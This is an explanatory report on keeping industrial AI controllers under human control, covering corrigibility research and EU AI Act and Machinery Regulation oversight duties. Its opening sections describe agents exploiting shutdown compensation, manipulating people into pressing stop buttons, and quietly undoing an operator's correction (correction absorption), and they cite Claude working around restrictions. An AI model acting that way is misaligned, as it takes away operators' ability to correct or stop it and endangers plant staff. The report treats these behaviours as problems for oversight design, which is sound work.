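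Compensating an agent so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the stop button has side effects. Suppose the ordering agent writes a small program to run the transfer pump overnight, and making that program obey the button takes an extra minute of work. The agent gains nothing from that minute, so it leaves the stop function out. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site.

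The agent can also exploit the way the compensation is calculated. Suppose it earns 10 points if a tanker delivers by midnight and none if it doesn't, with even odds, so its expected score from waiting is 5. The agent could arrange for something to press its shutdown button whenever the tanker fails to come. The button would then go unpressed only on nights when the tanker arrives, which are worth 10 points, so the compensation for a press would also rise to 10. The agent would double its expected score by ensuring it is shut down whenever a delivery fails, without improving the waterworks' supply.

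Even if an agent had a perfect incentive to shut down, its designers would still have to define what shutting down means. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in the middle of a construction project should halt its machinery at once, since a sudden stop might endanger people nearby. The agent would need a defined safe state, as a furnace does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that their robot has a positive reason to leave its switch working, whereas utility indifference produces at best a robot that doesn't care. That is an improvement, but it doesn't answer the objection that the robot's way of learning what people want may be badly specified. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than do harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an AI would manipulate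 people into pressing the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* considers this problem less serious than it looks, and an AI with access to its own button could press it itself. If the AI ran a chemical tank, the engineer would have to be certain that pressing the button was always easier for it than alarming the operator into doing so.

How much of this applies to a plant depends on what its AI can do. Soares and colleagues expected trouble only from agents with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling a button, deceiving people or building other agents. The tank's AI controller produces one number a minute and can't do any of these things. The ordering agent comes closer to that description because it reads messages, writes programs and uses other systems.

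Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases identified so far. These cases are relevant to the ordering agent because it is also a general-purpose model with access to other software. They are weak evidence about a controller that can only request an inflow, and working around a restriction to finish a task is different from resisting a shutdown. They still suggest that a plant should check what an agent does after a correction instead of assuming that it complied.

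### Measuring whether a correction worked

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a way to make that check, designed for military AI agents. An agent that replans can accept an order and then adjust the rest of its plan so that the order changes almost nothing, which Sahoo calls correction absorption. The *correction impact ratio* measures it:

correction impact ratio = actual change in behaviour / intended change in behaviour

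A ratio of 1 means the correction had its full effect, and a ratio near 0 means it had almost none. Before deployment, Sahoo would require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and at least 0.6 for moderate ones.

In the tank example, the result depends on when the engineer measures. Suppose the operator tells the AI controller to take in 30 cubic metres less overnight than it had planned. For the first hour, the controller cuts the inflow by 0.5 cubic metres per minute, which achieves the full reduction. For the next five hours, it pumps in 0.1 cubic metres per minute more than it had originally planned, which adds back all 30 cubic metres.

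Ratio after one hour: 30 / 30 = 1

Ratio after six hours: 0 / 30 = 0

An operator who checked after an hour would conclude that the controller had obeyed, so the measurement has to cover the whole period that the correction was meant to affect.

The ratio needs other adjustments before a plant could use it. Sahoo measures change as a distance, which has no direction, so raising the inflow by 0.2 when the operator asked for a cut of 0.2 could count as full compliance. A plant should count changes in the wrong direction as negative. Operators also can't tell from a low ratio what caused it, which might be a stuck valve or an upstream unit that cannot deliver less. A ratio of 0.9 is too lenient a standard for a stop. If the inlet carries 2 cubic metres per minute and closes only nine-tenths of the way, the remaining flow can still raise the tank from 4 metres to 4.5 in 50 minutes with no outflow.

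Sahoo defines a *control quality score* as the lowest of six measures, the ratio and five others. Above 0.8, the agents work normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, people monitor them more closely, and between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they need approval for each action, and below 0.2, they go to a safe state. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions.

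The paper illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data about a target, and the commander tells them to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target, a ratio of 0.4. These are the six measures at that moment, 28 minutes into the mission.

| Measure | What it would mean on the tank | Drones' score |
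|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The AI understands "keep it low tonight" as the operator meant it | 0.91 |
| Correction impact | The inflow changes as much as she asked | 0.67 |
| Agreement of beliefs | The AI and the operator are equally confident that the gauge is clean | 0.58 |
| Irreversible actions left | The AI has not used up its allowance of steps that nobody can undo | 0.71 |
| Time since the last briefing | The operator has recently confirmed what the AI is doing | 0.80 |
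| Group coherence | All the site's controllers respond to commands | 1.00 |

The lowest score is 0.58, so the drones are no longer allowed to take irreversible actions. Sahoo attributes the drop to the absorbed correction, but the 0.58 comes from the gap in beliefs. The absorbed correction scored 0.67, which is its ratio of 0.4 divided by a target of 0.6. On its own, that score would have led only to closer monitoring. It would not have set off the separate alert for poor corrections, which triggers only when a score is below 0.6. With a target of 0.6, an agent could ignore 60% of every moderate order without triggering the alert or any restriction.

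The scenario is also inconsistent, since it sometimes includes the ratio in the score without dividing it. The 0.4 would have triggered restrictions by itself if it had not been divided. A plant that adopts the measure should leave out the division and decide what ratio it will tolerate for each kind of correction.

Sahoo constructed the scenario and its figures, and has not tested them or the thresholds on a working system. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating against data. The score for agreement of beliefs needs particular care because it falls whenever the AI and the operator disagree, whoever is right. If the AI correctly concludes that the gauge is dirty but the operator trusts the reading, the lower score would restrict the AI despite its correct conclusion. An attacker could also fake a disagreement to force agents out of action, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance".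 On the tank this would do little harm, because the PLC would take over.

Sahoo would also occasionally send the agents small, harmless corrections that they cannot distinguish from routine commands. The tank's operator could ask for a level 2 centimetres lower and check the result an hour later. But a controller might follow these requests, which add almost nothing to the cost of pumping, and still counteract a correction that prevents it from pumping when electricity is cheap. The engineer should therefore include some expensive corrections in the tests, on nights when the plant can afford them.

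## What the law requires of designers and operators

Two European Union laws cover most of what the makers and users of industrial AI must do to keep people in control of it. The AI Act regulates AI in many fields, from recruitment to electricity supply. The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 sets safety requirements for machines with or without AI. Most of the duties relevant to an industrial plant do not apply yet.

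### Application dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. It took effect six days before that date, which older guides still give. The dates below are now in force.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: banned practices and staff training in AI |
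| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk AI in listed uses, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products. Also the deadline for new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start earlier if standards and guidelines were ready, and no later than the last two dates, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The final text fixes the dates, so the duties will start even if the standards are late.

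A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If one unit was sold before the requirements applied, later units of the same type are treated the same way, as long as the design stays the same. A supplier could therefore keep selling a 2027 controller for years. It is unclear whether retraining the controller's neural network every month would count as a significant change.

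The training duty already applies to any company that uses AI at work. Since the July amendments, the company must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### When an industrial system is high-risk

Industrial AI can count as high-risk in two main ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a pressure vessel, that needs an independent assessment before sale, or it can be a safety component in critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

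Both depend on the term "safety component". The July amendments exclude AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and automation, but include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker intended. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives two examples. An AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown qualifies because its purpose is safety. An AI that aims a farm sprayer can qualify even if its maker only wants to save chemicals, because it might spray someone.

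The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are harder to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load or shutdown, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. The Commission accepts that a forecasting tool's errors could affect grid stability, but does not class the tool as high-risk because the link to harm is not direct enough.

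These examples reflect draft guidelines from May 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that a final version is planned for the end of 2026.

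On this reading, the tank's AI controller is probably not high-risk. Its supplier sells it to cut pumping costs, but it might still be a safety component because a fault could overfill the tank. The separate trip and the overflow pipe count against that, since the Commission excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because independent safety systems keep working. Even if the controller were a safety component, it would be high-risk only if the equipment it belongs to also needed an independent assessment, which the Machinery Regulation makes compulsory for just six categories of product.

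According to a summary by the European Parliament, one of the six is safety components whose behaviour is fully or partially self-evolving through machine learning. A camera that uses a neural network to detect people in the bund and close the inlet could fall into this category. But the regulation has no technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. The term might cover only systems that keep learning in service, or it might also cover the far more common systems that learn before delivery and then stay fixed.

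If the broader reading prevails, the strictest rules will apply to the camera and not to the controller that decides how fast the tank fills. That is defensible, because people will rely on the camera for their safety. But a controller could then learn to fill the tank during the less careful operator's shift without coming under the high-risk rules.

### Maker, integrator and operating company

The AI Act calls the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name the *provider*, and the company that uses it the *deployer*. The provider of a high-risk system must design it for human oversight, document it, put it through a conformity assessment and correct faults found later. The deployer must use it as instructed and supervise it.

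An integrator, who combines products into a working installation, can become a provider too. If an integrator buys a general-purpose optimiser and sets it up to trigger the tank's shutdown, and this change of purpose makes the system high-risk, the integrator takes on the provider's duties. Under the July amendments, the original maker must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. A maker that has clearly ruled out conversion to high-risk use is exempt, and many suppliers may well write that exclusion into their contracts.

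Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modification, so the plant can end up in the same position as the integrator. Before rewiring a safety function, a process engineer should therefore find out whether the change counts as substantial.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. These measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

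The provider must deliver the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Operators need to understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it for anomalies. If the tank's AI were high-risk, its supplier would have to tell operators that residue makes the gauge read low, and give them a display where they could notice it.

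The duty is to enable people to remain **aware of automation bias**, not to prevent the bias. A warning in the manual might satisfy it, although the experiments on supervision suggest that people can know about a weakness and still miss the fault. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. In the tank example, the supplier can improve the screen, but only the plant can decide whether someone should watch it alone for 12 hours.

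Operators must be able to **interpret the system's output correctly**. For example, an operator who sees a requested inflow of 0.6 needs to know whether that is a prediction, a recommendation or a command already sent to the valve.

People must be able to decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse what it does. A supplier that kept the password for switching to manual control would have trouble meeting this requirement. Reversal is harder to provide because some effects, such as a spill, can't be undone.

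Operators must be able to intervene in the system or stop it. A stop button or similar procedure must bring it to a halt "in a safe state", which need not mean cutting the power.

### Logs and the deployer's duties

High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The requirement is less than the decision record an engineer would want, since the clause does not specifically mention refused requests or the authority behind an action.

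The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and longer where the system's purpose calls for it. If a gauge fouls slowly over a year, six months of logs may not reach back to when the trouble began.

The deployer must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could present a risk as defined in the Act, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

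A less noticeable duty is that a deployer who controls the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A plant that let its gauge read half a metre low would struggle to show that it had met this duty, and could not simply blame the supplier's model.

### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and is more concrete about machines than the AI Act. Its requirements for self-evolving systems apply to a machine's control system whether or not the AI is high-risk.

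The risk assessment must also cover how the machine may behave after sale. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A mobile robot's movement space could be a fenced yard. The tank has no movement space in the usual sense, but an engineer could define the controller's task as setting the inflow within the operating envelope.

The machine must also be correctable at all times so that it stays inherently safe. The regulation does not specify who must be able to correct it, how quickly a correction must take effect or how long it must last. A manufacturer might therefore argue that a controller meets the requirement even if it applies a correction for an hour and then cancels it overnight.

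The regulation's rules on records are stricter than the AI Act's. A self-evolving machine whose software performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Records of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. The regulation limits the purpose of both to showing the authorities that the machine complies, so a plant that wants records for its own accident investigations should require them in the contract.

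Driverless mobile machines need further functions. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the European farm-machinery association CEMA, describes a supervisor who receives information and alerts from the machine and can stop it, restart it or send it to a safe position. The regulation lets the supervisor take these actions remotely only while they can see the machine's working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. Together with the general ban on unexpected starts after a lost connection, these rules address the kind of restart that endangered workers in the two Australian mines.

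### How the two laws fit together

The AI Act was going to apply in full to high-risk AI in machinery, so one machine would have had to meet two sets of requirements. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery to a list of products for which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP, describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than removing them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

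The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on areas such as oversight, quality management, logs and incident reporting, but not Article 26, which covers deployers. Machinery manufacturers will therefore face oversight requirements similar to Article 14, while a plant that buys a machine may have no equivalent of Article 26's duty to appoint competent overseers. Workplace-safety law already requires employers to provide safe equipment and training, which partly fills this gap, but it does not deal specifically with AI.

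The full AI Act still seems to apply to machine AI that is high-risk for another reason, such as its role in a water supply. Suppose a waterworks runs the tank itself, and the AI system also shuts off the chemical when it predicts that too much will reach the drinking water. That function would probably make the system a safety component in the supply of water. If the supplier sells the system after 2 December 2027, the supplier and the waterworks would divide the work roughly as follows.

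| | Supplier | Waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | Manual switch, stop function that leaves the valves in a safe state, clear display of what the AI is requesting, automatic log | An accurate gauge, and any oversight measures the supplier has left to the user |
| **Document** | Instructions that state known weaknesses, technical file, conformity assessment, CE marking | Logs for at least six months, incident reports, notice to workers |
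| **Staff** | People who monitor the product in use and correct faults | Trained operators with the authority to stop the system, and someone they can call for support |

If the pump, motorised valve and controls together legally count as a machine, their supplier would also have to meet the Machinery Regulation from January 2027. The level switch at 4.5 metres is still necessary, because human oversight under the Act is meant in particular for risks that remain despite the other safeguards.

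### Western Australia, the United States and China

Western Australia places most of the legal responsibility on the company that runs the mine. Under the state's Work Health and Safety Act 2020, a business must protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. Approved codes of practice add detail. They are not binding, but a court may use them as evidence of what a company should have known and done. A company that used another method may show that it was at least as safe.

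Australia's model safety regulations, on which the state's are based, also contain a firmer rule for automatically operated equipment. A business must not let anyone work close to equipment that could start without warning unless suitable controls are in place. The near miss with the two driverless trucks is a clear example of what the rule is meant to prevent. Because the duty falls on the mine operator, it covers procedures and staffing that a rule for truck makers would miss. However, each operator must decide which controls are suitable.

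American rules for chemical plants also concentrate on the operating company. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety standard does not mention AI. It covers plants that hold more than set amounts of listed dangerous chemicals, and requires a written procedure for approving changes to their technology and equipment. Installing an AI controller would be such a change, and arguably so would each new version of its model. For national security uses of AI, Sharma and Pursiainen contrast the EU's precautionary approach with an American memorandum that makes human judgement the main check on AI, backed by central testing.

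In China, the Work Safety Law, as amended in 2021, makes the head of a company primarily responsible for safety. It also forbids companies to disable safety monitoring and alarm systems or falsify data from them. Both provisions apply whether or not a plant uses AI, which the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 encourages industry to adopt. Holding the head of the company responsible makes it less likely that only the night operator will be blamed, but it does not give her more time to act.

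### Guidance and standards

The 2025 guidance by CISA and its partner agencies creates no legal duties. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safe measures. An operator that ignores this advice might still have to explain why after an accident.

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, is also voluntary unless a contract or a national law makes it compulsory. The same is true of the ISO/IEC documents on controllability and on AI in safety functions. The first part of ISO 10218 is for robot makers, and the second is for those who integrate robots into working installations.

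The EU gives some standards legal effect without making them mandatory. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a *harmonised standard* in the Official Journal, authorities assume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A maker may choose another method, but must then show that the product meets those requirements.

### A duty to allow intervention, but no test of it

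Article 14 contains the word "effectively" but no measure of effectiveness. The Act sets no failure rate or response time for a human overseer, whereas safety integrity levels cap the failure rate of equipment. The operator in the earlier example needs seven minutes to act and has five. She may understand the system, know about automation bias, read the display correctly and have a working stop button. The supplier has then met every clause on paper, but she still cannot prevent the trip.

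The evidence companies are likely to collect does not establish how well a human reviewer performs either. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that an organisational chart is not enough and that a company should have a named reviewer, decision authority, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. That is much better than a chart, but only the record provides any evidence of the reviewer's performance, and it may stay nearly empty for years if faults are rare.

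Baum and colleagues argue that the models of oversight behind Article 14 assume identifiable points at which a person can step in, and that an AI agent taking hundreds of small actions may not have any. They think setting an agent's rules beforehand is arguably compatible with the article. If so, a regulator would have to judge the quality of those rules, which is harder than checking that a system has a stop button.

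The usual argument is that legislation should set the aim and leave the tests to harmonised standards, which engineers can revise more easily. Machine safety in Europe has long worked this way. A standard could usefully require a supplier to plant faults in a simulator and report how many of them trained operators correct in time.

No such standard exists yet. In July, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) described the postponement as giving the EU's standards committee time to publish the AI Act standards. EUROGIP reported in August that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation, although the regulation's safety requirements will apply without them. Until the Machinery Regulation has such standards, machinery makers may rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act once those become available.

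Even a good product standard would test the system with the supplier's operators, not with the plant's own night shift. The July amendments also allow standards on deployers' duties under the AI Act, which could close that gap for the waterworks. Deployers of AI that only the Machinery Regulation covers may have no such duty for a standard to spell out. If so, the plant would have to run the test with its own staff without waiting for a law to require it.
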